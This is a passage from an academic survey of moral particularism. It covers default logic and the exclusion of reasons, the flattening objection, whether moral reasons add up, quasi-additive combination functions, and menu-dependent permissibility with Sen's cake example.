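Logic makes the point more exact. In ordinary logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion. If all birds fly and Tweety is a bird, then Tweety flies, whatever else we learn about him. In 1980 the computer scientist Raymond Reiter introduced default logic to handle rules with exceptions, where new information can remove a conclusion. In *Reasons as Defaults*, the philosopher John Horty (2007) develops default logic into a theory of reasons and applies the theory to Dancy's argument.

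A default rule, X → Y, permits the conclusion Y, given X, unless something interferes. For example, one default is that if Tweety is a bird, he flies, and another is that if Tweety is a penguin, he does not fly. If he is a penguin, and therefore a bird, the rules conflict. Horty settles the conflict by giving the rules an order of priority. The penguin rule has priority because it is more specific, so we conclude that Tweety does not fly.

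Ranking reasons by priority is enough when one outweighs another, but some reasons drop out without being outweighed. Horty, in *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, gives the example of a drug that makes everything look red. Learning that she has taken it gives someone reason to ignore an object's red appearance, but no reason to think the object isn't red. In a practical example from Joseph Raz, Colin promises his wife that he will consider only their son's interests when choosing a school. Colin's worry that private schooling undermines public education may be justified, but he has promised to leave it out of the decision. Horty represents such cases with statements of the form Out(δ), which means that the rule δ is excluded and can't apply.

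Horty does not work through a promise made under threat, but it has the same structure. Let P mean that Anna promised to pay, T that Ben threatened her, and K that she pays. When K is a conclusion, it means that she ought to pay. There are two default rules:

δ₁: P → K

δ₂: T → Out(δ₁)

To find out what follows, choose some of the rules to rely on, and add their conclusions to the known facts. Then check which rules apply. A rule applies if its condition follows from what one now has, nothing excludes it, and neither an accepted conclusion nor a stronger rule whose condition also holds contradicts it. The choice is stable if the rules that apply are exactly the ones chosen. (Horty adds a requirement to stop rules from supporting themselves in a circle, but it makes no difference here.) With two rules there are four possible choices:

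| Rules relied on | Rules that apply if there was no threat | Rules that apply if there was a threat |
|---|---|---|
| None | δ₁ | δ₁ and δ₂ |
| δ₁ | δ₁ (stable) | δ₁ and δ₂ |
| δ₂ | None | δ₂ (stable) |
| δ₁ and δ₂ | None | δ₂ |

If there was no threat, the only stable choice is to rely on δ₁, and it follows that Anna ought to pay. If there was a threat, relying on δ₁ alone isn't stable, because δ₂ also applies. Relying on both isn't stable either, because δ₂ excludes δ₁. The only stable choice is then to rely on δ₂ alone, and it no longer follows that she ought to pay. Nor does it follow that she ought not to pay, so she is free to do as she likes.

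An alternative model lets another reason outweigh the promise. It replaces δ₂ with a rule of higher priority than δ₁: if paying would reward a threat, don't pay. The promise still counts, but the stronger rule defeats it, so Anna ought not to pay. That conclusion seems too strong, because she does nothing wrong if she would rather pay and forget the whole business. The model with an exclusion gives the better result.

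For Horty, a reason is the condition of a default rule, provided that the condition holds and nothing excludes the rule. So P is a reason when Anna promises freely but not when Ben threatens her. Two fixed rules thus produce the variation that holism requires. A reversal takes a few more rules. The fact that a remark is funny can be the condition of two rules, one for making the remark and one against, with a funeral excluding the first and the absence of a funeral excluding the second. A rule that excludes another can also be excluded itself. If Anna writes to Ben when he is safely in prison and tells him that she will stand by her promise, a third rule could exclude δ₂, and δ₁ would apply again.

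Dancy and Schroeder think that excluding a reason is an extreme case of weakening it. Horty once modelled exclusion this way, by giving a rule a priority below some threshold, but he came to doubt this approach. If it were right, any reason weaker than an excluded one would be excluded too. Suppose a captain orders a soldier to advance, a major orders him not to, and a colonel tells him to ignore the major. The captain's order ranks below the major's, but the soldier should now obey it. A defender of the weakening view could reply that the colonel has reduced the major's order to nothing and left the ranks as they were.

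### Where the exclusions end

Default logic takes the rules as given. Nair and Horty (2014), in *The Logic of Reasons*, think that a logic of reasons need not tell us which reasons there are, just as ordinary logic need not tell us which premises are true. But generalists and particularists disagree about the rules themselves. The rule δ₂ deals only with threats. Anna might also have promised because Ben lied to her, or while she was drunk, or when she was nine years old. Each case needs another exclusion, and some exclusions will need exclusions of their own. The logic does not settle whether this list ends, which would make this part of morality codifiable, or never ends, as Holton thinks.

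Horty's system does have one advantage over Holton's "that's it" clause. Anna can draw a conclusion without first establishing that no further principle applies. She reasons from the facts and rules she has, and withdraws the conclusion if an exclusion turns up. She can therefore use an incomplete list, although it will sometimes give the wrong answer.

Default rules also have to be learned. Thomason, reviewing Horty's book *Reasons as Defaults* in 2012, asks what distinguishes an exception to a default from evidence that the default is false, and doubts that anyone has a good answer. If a whole village excuses a man for breaking a promise to a moneylender, the villagers may be making an exception for debts, or they may have no general rule about keeping promises. Anyone inferring people's default rules from their verdicts would have to decide between these explanations.

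### Pain and shoelaces

Particularists also have grounds for wanting some order among moral reasons. Margaret Little wrote that any feature of a situation can matter morally in the right context, from the colour of someone's shoelaces to the day of the week. But if every feature can count for an act, against it or not at all, then pain seems to have no closer connection with wrongness than shoelace colour does. Philosophers call this the flattening objection, because particularism seems to put all features on the same level. Little and Mark Lance raised it even though both are sympathetic to particularism.

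Utilitarians and Kantians can agree that the colour of someone's shoelaces sometimes matters morally, because wearing red ones might start a fight or keep a promise. In these cases, the reason comes from the fight or the promise. McKeever and Ridge complain that particularists, who need the colour itself to be a reason, never give an example where it is.

Dancy answers the objection by saying that some reasons "arrive switched on". Pain counts against an act unless something switches it off, but shoelace colour matters only if something switches it on. He calls reasons like pain default reasons, meaning that they need no enabler. (The term has little to do with Horty's default rules, which cover reasons of every kind.) McKeever and Ridge reply that every reason needs at least one enabler, since nobody has a reason to do what she can't do. They allow Dancy to set aside enablers that all reasons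 share, but they think the distinction between default reasons and other reasons still fails.

Suppose that pain counts against an act unless it is part of an achievement or a deserved punishment. Pain then seems to be a default reason with two disablers. But we could equally say that it needs an enabler, namely that it is neither part of an achievement nor deserved. Mentioning this condition could help someone who was puzzled about why the pain counted. By the same method, any reason with a disabler also needs an enabler. Since default reasons need no enabler, only invariant reasons can then be default reasons. But holists wanted default reasons to explain how pain could be special without being invariant.

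Cullity's point about explanation may help Dancy, because if the absence of a disabler isn't normally part of why something is a reason, it isn't automatically an enabler. But Cullity makes explanation depend on what people can reasonably expect, which brings Dancy close to a reading of default reasons that McKeever and Ridge themselves think acceptable. On that reading, pain is a default reason because everyone knows that it nearly always counts against an act, so we needn't add that nothing unusual is going on. McKeever and Ridge imagine rational creatures with shells like crabs, who hardly ever feel pain except in athletic competition and so would not assume that it counts against an act. This reading therefore accounts for the difference between pain and shoelaces in our world but doesn't give it any deeper basis.

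Väyrynen reaches the related conclusion that default reasons give particularism no special support, because how often a default reason holds depends on contingent facts about the world that no theory of reasons should try to settle. Generalists can also use default reasons.

Lance and Little try to distinguish central reasons from marginal ones by how we understand them. Perhaps we can understand why pain counts in favour of a just punishment only if we understand how it normally counts against an act, but can understand the normal case without the punishment. McKeever and Ridge find this asymmetry interesting, but they deny that it separates central reasons from marginal ones. Deception is surely central, and in their view it never counts in favour of an act, so it has no reversed case to explain. And a puritan who thought that pleasure never counted in favour of anything could still understand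 why a sadist's pleasure counts against what he does. McKeever and Ridge instead deny that shoelace colour is ever a reason in itself. A holist could accept this and still think that pain's force as a reason varies with context, but she would have to give up the idea that anything can be a reason.

Tuck (2025), in *Moral Particularism and the Non-Flatness Requirement*, agrees that the particularists' replies fail, including the appeal to default reasons, but thinks particularists don't need them. The objection assumes that the whole moral landscape must have a shape we can know. Tuck argues that nobody could know this shape, and that nobody needs to, because people only ever decide what to do in the situation they are in. In that situation the landscape isn't flat. If a man's boots are crushing someone's fingers, the pain is a strong reason for him to move, while the colour of his laces is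 no reason to do anything.

This is a reasonable account of how someone can act well without a theory, but it is less convincing as an answer to the objection. Lance and Little asked why pain matters in so many situations and shoelace colour in hardly any, and judging each situation separately doesn't explain that pattern. Tuck also says that there is no particular answer to why we take anything to be a reason, and that we just accept that there are reasons and learn their weights by comparing them. Anna could learn from such comparisons that a free promise to Ben matters more than a new coat and more than a weekend away, but she would not yet know whether it matters more than both together.

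## Whether reasons can be added up

If reasons add up like weights on a scale, Anna can weigh the new coat and the weekend away together against her promise to Ben. If the promise has a weight of 5 and each of the others has a weight of 3, the two together outweigh the promise by 6 to 5. But if she wants both only to cheer herself up, and either would do that, the second adds almost nothing and the promise outweighs them.

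According to the additive model, reasons always combine by addition. Keeling (2021), in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, states the model exactly. A situation has *n* morally relevant factors, each of which either holds or doesn't. The number xᵢ is 1 if factor *i* holds and −1 if it doesn't. Each factor also has a weight wᵢ, which is positive if the factor counts for the act and negative if it counts against. The act is permitted if

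w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > 0

and not otherwise. This version has a strict threshold. A version with a weak threshold also permits the act when the sum is exactly 0.

Keeling's first illustration is going to the dentist, where the factors are whether one has a toothache and whether one has to pay. Give the toothache a weight of 3 and the charge a weight of −1:

| Toothache? | Charge? | Sum | Go? |
|---|---|---|---|
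| Yes | Yes | 3 − 1 = 2 | Yes |
| Yes | No | 3 + 1 = 4 | Yes |
| No | Yes | −3 − 1 = −4 | No |
| No | No | −3 + 1 = −2 | No |

A toothache raises the sum by 6 whether or not there is a charge. This makes the model attractive, because one can find out how much each factor matters without looking at the others. The model also fits the experience of being pulled in two directions by a hard decision.

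### The additive fallacy

Moral philosophers often test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives an example from James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to drown his own cousin, but finds the boy unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Jones seems no better than Smith. Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die, and that if most killings are worse, some other factor must make them worse.

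Kagan (1988) objected in *The additive fallacy* that this inference assumes the additive model, in which changing one factor from −1 to 1 changes the sum by 2wᵢ, whatever the other factors are. So if the difference between killing and letting die changes nothing in the bathroom cases, its weight must be 0, and it can't change anything in any other case. Without the model, we can't infer anything about one pair of cases from another.

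Another pair of cases seems to give the opposite result. In an example adapted from Philippa Foot, a woman is rushing five injured people to hospital. In one version, she drives past a man who will die unless she stops. In the other, she drives over a man lying in the road. The second seems far worse, so by Rachels' method killing is in itself worse than letting die. Kagan also asked why reasons should combine by addition rather than, say, multiplication. A factor that doubles the badness of an act makes a bad act much worse but doesn't change a harmless one.

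This is a good objection to Rachels' method, but it doesn't refute the additive model. Suppose killing has a weight of −8, letting die has −4, and saving the five has +6. Driving past then scores 2 and is permitted, while driving over the man scores −2 and is wrong. Smith scores −8 and Jones −4, so both act wrongly. The model gives a plausible verdict on all four acts. It goes wrong only if we also take the scores to measure how bad each act is, because Smith's act would then be worse than Jones's.

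Warren Quinn gave a reason not to read them that way. He thought killing needs a stronger justification than letting die, but that the blame someone deserves for an unjustified act depends mostly on motive and expected harm, which were the same for Smith and Jones. Others deny that the two are morally equal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frances Kamm thinks that if killing one of the men would bring the child back to life, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones.

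### Exactly one, either, or both

The additive model can't produce some patterns of verdicts, whatever the weights. In Keeling's example, a bomb that would destroy all life on Earth has one switch in London and one in Chicago, and it goes off only if one switch is up and the other is down. Both are now up. Two villains, unaware of each other, plan to flip a different switch each at midnight. If exactly one of them gets past the guards, we ought to panic. If both do, the switches will match again and the bomb won't go off, so we have no need to panic.

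Let x₁ stand for the London villain's success and x₂ for the Chicago villain's, and suppose that panic is right when the sum is greater than some threshold *t*. The weights would have to satisfy four conditions:

- Only the London villain succeeds: w₁ − w₂ > *t*
- Only the Chicago villain succeeds: −w₁ + w₂ > *t*
- Both succeed: w₁ + w₂ ≤ *t*
- Neither succeeds: −w₁ − w₂ ≤ *t*

Adding the first two conditions gives 0 > 2*t*, so *t* is negative. Adding the last two gives 0 ≤ 2*t*, so *t* is not negative. This is a contradiction, so no choice of weights and threshold meets all four conditions. (Keeling gives the proof for a threshold of 0.) If the four situations are drawn as the corners of a square, the additive model separates right from wrong with a straight line, and no straight line can put two opposite corners on one side and the other two on the other.

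Defenders of the model, whom Keeling calls additivists, have two replies. They can say that the real reason to panic is that the bomb will go off, not that a villain got past some guards. Or they can say that the villain's success is a derivative reason, which counts only because of a more basic one, and that only basic reasons add up. Keeling allows that either reply might work here, so he bases his main argument on more ordinary cases.

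In some cases, either of two reasons is enough to make an act right. Suppose you promised your grandmother that you would give money to homeless people when you could afford it, and you now pass a homeless person in need. The promise alone would make giving right, and so would kindness. In other cases, both reasons are necessary. A prosecutor asks a witness to confirm that she saw the defendant plotting against the state. Confirming it would be dishonest if she saw nothing of the kind, and unjust if the state is illegitimate and the defendant had good cause to plot. She should confirm it only if doing so would be both honest and just.

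Give both factors a weight of 1 in each case:

| Factors that hold | Sum | Verdict if either is enough | Verdict if both are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | Right | Right |
| Only one | 0 | Right | Wrong |
| Neither | −2 | Wrong | Wrong |

A weak threshold, which counts 0 as right, fits the homeless person but not the witness, and a strict threshold does the reverse. Changing the weights doesn't help. With a strict threshold, "either is enough" requires both w₁ − w₂ > 0 and −w₁ + w₂ > 0, which add up to 0 > 0. With a weak threshold, "both are necessary" requires both expressions to be less than 0, which is also impossible. So whichever threshold additivists choose, their model can't fit an ordinary kind of case.

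Additivists might deny that one of the two kinds of case exists. Keeling thinks this would cause them serious problems. If there are no cases where either of two reasons would be enough on its own, something must prevent two sufficient reasons from occurring together. One reason can't cancel the other, because the additive model doesn't allow reasons to interfere with each other. If there are no cases where both reasons are needed, addition could be replaced by the simpler rule that an act is right if there is at least one sufficient reason for it.

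They might instead move the threshold by adding a constant *b* to the sum. With *b* = 1, one reason is enough, and with *b* = −1, both are necessary. Keeling objects that *b* acts as an extra reason, although it doesn't correspond to anything people weigh when they deliberate. He also asks what makes *b* positive in one case and negative in another. Answering that one reason is enough in the first case and not in the second would be circular. The sign of *b* doesn't seem to depend on which reasons are present either, because the same two can occur in both kinds of case. Suppose a student learns that the examiners have given her a friend's high mark and given the friend her low one. Telling the friend would be both honest and just, as with the witness, but here Keeling thinks that either reason would be enough.

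Making the weights imprecise doesn't help either. Suppose each weight could be anything between 0.5 and 1. When only one factor holds, the sum could be anything between −0.5 and 0.5. If an act is right only when the sum is positive for every choice of weights in that range, both factors are necessary. If the sum has to be positive for only one choice of weights, either factor is enough on its own.

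A better reply is that absent factors need not all have the same value. Keeling considers giving every absent factor the value 0 instead of −1, and shows that the model can then handle cases where either reason is enough but not cases where both are necessary. If you never promised your grandmother anything, you just have one less reason to give, so 0 seems correct. If the witness's statement is not honest, it is dishonest, which counts against making it, so −1 seems correct. With these values, a strict threshold gives the right verdicts in both cases. The sums for giving are 2, 1 and 0 when both reasons, one or neither holds, and the corresponding sums for the witness are 2, 0 and −2. The student's case works like the grandmother's if telling her friend could be honest without involving justice at all.

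Mathematically, this reply also moves the threshold, but it explains why the threshold moves. Keeling's dilemma is therefore less damaging than it looks. The bomb remains a problem, because changing the values of the absent factors only changes the weights and the threshold, and the proof holds for all weights and thresholds.

### The price of interactions

The bomb is easy to deal with if we add a term for the two factors together:

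w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₁₂x₁x₂

The product x₁x₂ is −1 when exactly one factor holds and 1 otherwise. If w₁₂ is −1 and the other weights are 0, the sum is 1 when exactly one villain succeeds and −1 in the other situations. The last term is an interaction. Anna's case needed an interaction between the promise and the threat, and it needs a three-factor term if she later assures Ben that she will pay. A further exception would need a four-factor term.

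Each added factor doubles the number of coefficients in the complete model, which includes every interaction. With two factors, the model has four coefficients: a constant, two single weights and one interaction. With three factors, it has eight. In general, it has one coefficient for every possible set of factors, including the empty set, so n factors give 2ⁿ coefficients, and 20 factors give 1,048,576.

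There are also exactly 2ⁿ possible situations, and the complete model can fit any verdicts on them at all. With two factors, for example, the expression

(1 + x₁)(1 − x₂) / 4

is 1 when the first factor holds and the second doesn't, and 0 in the other three situations. One can write a similar expression for every situation, multiply it by 1 if the act is right there and by −1 if it is wrong, and add up the results. Multiplied out, the total contains only a constant, single factors and products of factors. The complete model is thus the table of situations and verdicts in another notation. It can describe a sensible morality, but it can equally describe one in which promises bind only if an even number of the other 19 factors hold.

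So an equation can represent dependence on context, but this is not very interesting. If there were only 20 morally relevant factors, each either present or absent, morality would be codifiable even if every factor interacted with every other. Particularists therefore have to say that the list of relevant factors never ends, or that some factors vary by degrees in ways no formula captures.

The live question is how many interactions morality needs. If factors interact only in pairs, 20 of them need 211 coefficients: a constant, 20 single weights and 190 interactions. If they also interact in threes, they need 1,351. A model with 211 coefficients would fit on a page or two, and a few plain counterexamples could refute it. No set of verdicts could count against the model with a million. Philosophers who collect cases like the bomb show that morality needs more than zero interactions, which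 is a long way from showing that it needs all of them. (Experimenters can look for interactions in people's choices, though these might differ from the ones in morality itself.)

### Interactions under another name

Additivists often answer an apparent interaction by finding another reason. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, discusses a view with a long history, usually credited to Kant, that happiness makes things better if the person is virtuous and worse if she is vicious. As an illustration he gives a value of 6 to a virtuous person who is happy, 4 to a virtuous person who is unhappy, 2 to a vicious person who is unhappy and 0 to a vicious person who is happy. Let *g* be 1 for virtue and −1 for vice, and let *h* be 1 for happiness and −1 for unhappiness. The formula

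value = 3 + 2*g* + *gh*

then gives all four numbers. Happiness has no weight of its own in this formula and matters only through its interaction with virtue.

Schwarz, in *Is value additive?*, proposes that Kant must have cared about whether people get what they deserve, as well as about virtue and happiness. If *d* is 1 when they do and −1 when they don't, the formula becomes 3 + 2*g* + *d*, which is a plain sum. But *d* is 1 exactly when a virtuous person is happy or a vicious one is unhappy, so it always equals *gh*, the old interaction under a new name. The same is true of the reply about the bomb, since "the bomb will go off" holds exactly when one villain succeeds and the other fails.

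Still, some names for reasons explain more than others. People understood the idea of desert long before anyone wrote a formula multiplying virtue by happiness, and they use it to explain their views on prizes and prison sentences. A reason invented for one case and useful nowhere else would explain nothing.

Brown proves that one can always find parts whose values add up to the value of the whole, if anything can count as a part. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, worth 6, 4 and 2. Let "not the first outcome" be worth 0, "not the second" 2 and "not the third" 4. If the first outcome occurs, the second and third do not, so the total is 2 + 4 = 6. The same method gives 4 for the second outcome and 2 for the third. Nobody would think the first outcome is good because it is neither of the others, and Brown finds it very implausible that such parts explain the value of the whole. He concludes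 that additivity is an important claim only about things whose parts can exist separately, like the two halves of a painting. The claim is often false of such things, because a painting can be good for the contrast between its halves even if neither half contains any contrast.

Schwarz agrees that additivity is compatible with any values for complete situations, and treats it as a guide to thinking about value. He thinks that someone whose values don't add up hasn't yet worked out what she ultimately cares about. He also thinks that the important underlying condition is separability. A factor is separable if a given change to it always makes things better, or always worse, whatever the other factors are. In Kant's example, desert is separable but happiness isn't. Separability concerns only what is better than what, but with some technical assumptions it guarantees that one can find numbers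 that add up. Schwarz admits that these assumptions may fail. A reader of his post pointed out that one of them could be false if the happiness of deserving people always mattered more than that of undeserving people.

Particularism can also be defined as the claim that no factors are separable. This is a stronger view than Dancy's, because a single factor that always counts the same way, such as the dog's suffering in Crisp's example, would refute it.

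### What one reason contributes

If nothing is separable, it is hard to say what calling something a reason means. Berker raises this problem for philosophers who accept holism and also deny that any finite formula could express the combinatorial function. He asks what they could mean by saying that Anna's promise is a reason to pay.

When holists call the promise a reason to pay, they can't mean that paying would be right if the promise were the only relevant fact. If that is true, it is true in every context, so the promise would always be a reason, which holists deny. They also can't mean that paying would be less right without the promise, since removing one fact may change the force of all the others. In Dancy's example, doing something for a friend may be good partly because it expresses the friendship, even if doing it for someone who wasn't a friend would be better still.

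Perhaps they mean that the promise contributes to making it right to pay. Berker thinks this makes sense if reasons add up, and makes less sense the further the rule for combining them is from addition. Let r₁ and r₂ be the strengths of two reasons, positive for reasons to act and negative for reasons against. If the total case for the act is r₁³ + r₂, reasons against still count against it, because the cube of a negative number is negative. If it is r₁² + r₂, a reason against with r₁ = −3 adds 9 to the case for acting. If it is r₁ × r₂, a reason to act can strengthen or weaken the case for acting, depending on whether the other reason is for or against.

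Berker calls a function quasi-additive if reasons for an act always raise the total and reasons against always lower it. He thinks particularists need the combinatorial function to be quasi-additive, or their talk of reasons makes no sense. But most possible functions aren't, and he doubts that particularists could know that this one is if, as they believe, nobody could write it down. He compares them to physicists who think that the pull of one particle on another depends on all the other particles, and that no finite rule describes either this dependence or how the pulls combine. Such physicists could hardly explain what they meant by a single pull.

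Lechler (2012), in *Do Particularists Have a Coherent Notion of a Reason for Action?*, answers with a quasi-additive function that has no finite formula. In some situations the function adds up the reasons, and in others it doubles the strength of the reasons against before adding, but no finite statement can specify which situations are which. If a reason for has strength 5 and a reason against has strength 3, the total is 2 in the first kind of situation and −1 in the second. The verdict changes, but the reason against lowers the total in both cases.

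Berker had tried to block this kind of answer by showing that two well-behaved rules can make a badly behaved function when someone joins them together. His example is:

*t* = r₁ + r₂ − 500 if r₁ = 10

*t* = r₁ + r₂ otherwise

Each line would be quasi-additive if it applied everywhere. But when r₁ is 10, the total is r₂ − 490, so a reason in favour of the act counts heavily against it. Lechler replies that this happens only with certain rules, and that doubling isn't one of them. She is right, and her one example shows that a function can be quasi-additive without having a finite formula.

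It is less clear that this helps actual particularists. Lechler concedes that Dancy would want much more variety than two rules. She suggests that particularists could believe the function is quasi-additive because it has been in every case they have considered. But this is inductive evidence, and relying on it is awkward for particularists, who warn against expecting the next case to be like the last.

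Dancy also says that a second reason on the same side can weaken a case. Lechler illustrates this with a choice between two bars. One has live music, but the musicians are bad, which counts against going there. Then we learn that they play folk music, which we don't much like, so that counts against going too. But we mind bad playing less in folk music, so the bar now seems less unattractive. In made-up numbers, the bad playing first counts −6. Once we know about the folk music, the bad playing counts −3 and the folk music −1, so the total rises from −6 to −4. Lechler separates the folk music's direct contribution of −1 from its indirect effect on another reason. She thinks we can still make sense of calling something a reason as long as its direct contribution has the correct sign.

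*Exploring Alternatives to the Simple Model* (2011) raises a similar problem for philosophers who would instead give up addition and keep each reason's contribution constant. They too would need to explain what a contribution is.

### Fixing the weights first

In the folk-music case, the final total is still the sum of −3 and −1, which is −4. Tucker (2022), in *A Holist Balance Scale*, makes this into a general defence of addition. He thinks that context first determines how much each reason weighs, and that those weights then add up. Physical weight works the same way. Three children weigh less in space than at home, but in either place their combined weight is the sum of their separate weights.

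Tucker's main example is a benefit that one could give to Bert, to Ernie or to both. If only one of them can benefit, the reason to help him weighs 10. If both can, the two reasons together weigh 18 rather than 20, because each further benefit matters a little less. Tucker says this apparent counterexample is consistent with addition, because each reason weakens the other, so that each weighs 9 when both can benefit.

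Tucker also limits which considerations we should weigh. Horty describes a runner for whom heat and rain are each a reason to stay at home but together make a weaker reason, because rain makes the heat easier to bear. Tucker answers that heat and rain count only because they would make the run miserable, so we should weigh the misery. He also says we should not count anything twice. We have a reason not to shoot someone because it would cause pain, and another because it would cause severe pain, but adding these reasons together would be like weighing a phone and then adding the weight of its processor.

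Dalia Drai objects that someone who can adjust the weights like this can explain away any counterexample. Tucker replies that we often know which acts are permissible before we know why, and that we can infer the weights from those verdicts, much as physicists infer what electrons are doing from events they can observe. The method is principled as long as a feature that changes a weight in one case also changes it in many others.

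Tucker gives an example of how one might choose between two explanations of the same verdict. A man may save his wife instead of two strangers. Perhaps his marriage is an additional reason to save her, or perhaps it strengthens the reason that her own life gives him. Either could make his reasons for saving her as strong as his reasons for saving the strangers. But on the first explanation, he might think that he ought to save the strangers if he had only his wife to lose, but that he would lose his marriage too. Tucker finds this comically awkward and prefers the second explanation. That seems correct, but the evidence for it comes from how a decent husband thinks, since both explanations give the same total.

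The claim that 18 is 9 plus 9 is not very informative by itself, because any total can be divided among the reasons for it in other ways, such as 10 plus 8. A general rule for the weights is much more informative. Suppose a reason to help one person weighs 10 on its own and loses 1 unit for every other person who can benefit. Three people then weigh 8 each, or 24 together, but ten people weigh 1 each, which implies, implausibly, that helping all ten matters no more than helping one. Suppose instead that each further benefit adds 80 per cent of what the previous one added. Two people still make 18 and three make 24.4, but the total can never reach 50, so no number of such benefits could outweigh a single reason of weight 50. People will disagree about whether to accept this, but it is a claim about morality. The moral implications of Tucker's proposal depend almost entirely on rules like these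 rather than on the addition.

His proposal also makes addition much less useful. Since Bert's benefit weighs 10 in one context and 9 in another, we can't measure it in one pair of cases and assume it weighs the same elsewhere, as Rachels tried to do with killing.

Tucker thinks that only finitely many features of a context can affect a reason's weight, because otherwise it would be misleading to speak of weight. If he is right, holism about weights does not support particularism. But a particularist could reject this limit and still hold that weights add up. Lechler's function is an example, if we say that some contexts double the weight of the reasons against. The weights then add up exactly in every situation, even though no finite rule specifies them.

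## When the available options change what is right

If the reasons for and against each option add up to a total, the right option would seem to be the one with the highest total. A utility function gives each option a number, so that the options to choose are always those with the highest numbers. Despite the name, the numbers need not measure anyone's pleasure or profit. Anna could give a low number to breaking a promise and a much lower one to threatening somebody with a knife. But an option has to keep the same number whatever else is available, and moral judgements of an option sometimes depend on the alternatives.

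### What a single scale assumes

Of any two numbers, either one is higher or they are equal. A utility function therefore makes every pair of options comparable. Suppose Anna can spend a year either nursing her grandmother or teaching 20 children to read, and neither seems better. If the two were equally good, teaching 21 children would be better than nursing. Yet it may still seem that she could rightly do either. The verdicts would then be:

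- Nursing or teaching 20: either is permissible.
- Nursing or teaching 21: either is permissible.
- Teaching 20 or teaching 21: only teaching 21 is permissible.

No utility function is consistent with all three verdicts. Teaching 20 and teaching 21 would both need the same utility as nursing, and therefore as each other, but teaching 21 also has to have a higher utility than teaching 20. Someone who believes in a single scale can reply that nursing is either better or worse than teaching, and that Anna judges either choice permissible only because she can't tell which is better.

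If some options really are incomparable, a model needs a rule for choosing between them. The rule could require a permissible option to be at least as good as every alternative. Neither nursing nor teaching would then be permissible, and Anna would face a moral dilemma, meaning that she couldn't avoid acting wrongly. Or the rule could require only that no alternative is better, which would make both permissible. Brown (2011) defends this more lenient rule in *Consequentialize This*. He imagines promising to show someone one of the most impressive sights in Britain and taking them to Salisbury Cathedral. That person could complain if Stonehenge were more impressive, but not if the two sights couldn't be compared.

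A utility function also can't fit a morality on which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It gives each option a number, and if A's number is higher than B's, and B's is higher than C's, then A's must be higher than C's.

A less obvious assumption concerns priority. Suppose that relieving suffering always matters more than giving pleasure, however slight the relief and however great the pleasure, so that pleasure only breaks ties. Let *a* be the amount of suffering an option relieves, which can be any real number, and suppose for simplicity that the pleasure it gives is either 1 or 2. Dean, in *Utility Maximization 2*, gives a short proof that no utility function *u* can represent a priority like this:

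1. For every *a*, *u*(*a*, 2) > *u*(*a*, 1), because pleasure breaks the tie. So there is a gap between these two numbers.
2. If *b* is greater than *a*, then *u*(*b*, 1) > *u*(*a*, 2), because relief has priority. So the gap for *b* lies entirely above the gap for *a*.
3. Every gap contains at least one fraction, meaning a ratio of two whole numbers. Since the gaps don't overlap, every real number *a* has a fraction of its own.
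4. But one can put all the fractions in a single list, and no list contains all the real numbers. There aren't enough fractions, so *u* can't exist.

The proof needs relief to vary continuously. A priority for keeping promises is easy to represent, because broken promises come in whole numbers. If an option breaks *v* promises and brings an amount of pleasure *w*, which is 0 or more, the function

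*u* = −*v* + *w* / (1 + *w*)

does the job. The fraction never reaches 1, so no amount of pleasure makes up for one broken promise. Dean also shows that a utility function exists whenever one can put all the options in a list, so it would be enough to measure suffering to the nearest thousandth of a unit. And even when there is no utility function, the rule itself takes one sentence: compare the suffering, and compare the pleasure only if there is a tie. A morality can therefore be codifiable without fitting on a single numerical scale.

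### The biggest slice

A different problem arises when the ranking seems to change with the available options. In *What Matters and How it Matters*, Dietrich and List (2017) adapt the economist Amartya Sen's example about cake into a question about permissibility. At a dinner party, it is greedy to take the biggest slice. If the host offers a big, a medium and a small slice, a guest may take the medium or the small one. If somebody has already taken the big slice, the medium one is the biggest left, and only the small one is permissible.

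No utility function gives both verdicts. When all three slices are available, the medium and small slices are both permissible, so they must have the same number. When the big slice is gone, only the small one is permissible, so it must have a higher number than the medium one. A ranking without numbers fails too, because the small slice would still have to be both level with the medium slice and above it.

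Changes of this kind can look like confusion. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) gives the example of someone who chooses apple pie over brownies, but switches to brownies on learning that there is also chocolate mousse. We might well doubt that he knows what he wants. The polite guest's choices change in a similar way, and yet she isn't confused at all. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded that nobody can tell whether a pattern of choices is consistent just by looking at the choices. One also has to know the person's aims, values or norms. (In laboratory experiments, too, extra options change how much money people give away.)

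Sometimes a new option changes a choice because of what it reveals. In another of Sen's examples, a man invites a woman he has just met to have a coffee with him, and she accepts. When he adds that they could smoke marijuana instead, she decides to go home. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, point out that the new option gives her information about the man. She cares about the sort of person she has coffee with, and she could say so without mentioning what else he offered. The guest's concern in the cake example is different, because "the biggest slice on offer" can't be defined without referring to the other slices. Of the two examples, only the cake suggests that what is right can depend on the options themselves, and not just on what they reveal.

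The inconsistency disappears if taking the medium slice when there is a bigger one and taking it when there isn't count as two different options, because we can then rank one above the other. Bhattacharyya and colleagues develop a general method for separating options in this way, but they don't think it answers Sen. To know when two ways of taking the medium slice count as different, we have to know what the guest is trying to do. If she were on a diet, for example, the size of the other slices would make no difference.

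A rule that depends on the options can still be short and exact. *Never Choose the Uniquely Largest* (Baigent and Gaertner, 1996) studies someone who takes the second-largest item if one item is larger than all the others, and otherwise takes one of the largest. It gives a complete set of conditions that identify this behaviour.

### Which properties matter, and how

Dietrich and List's framework covers such rules without redescribing the options. They first developed it in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (2016) to explain what people choose, and then replaced "chosen" with "permissible". A context *K* is a situation in which someone has to choose, and [*K*] is the set of options available in it. A context can also include who is choosing, what happened earlier and the local customs. A rightness function *R* assigns to each context *K* the set *R*(*K*) of permissible options.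 If *R*(*K*) is empty, the person faces a moral dilemma.

The rightness function gives only the verdicts. To explain them, Dietrich and List use properties, which belong to an option in a context. They distinguish three kinds, which they illustrate with a menu:

- An option property depends only on the option. A vegetarian dish is vegetarian on any menu.
- A context property depends only on the context, such as that the menu has at least two dishes.
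- A relational property depends on both. A dish can have the most calories on one menu but not on another.

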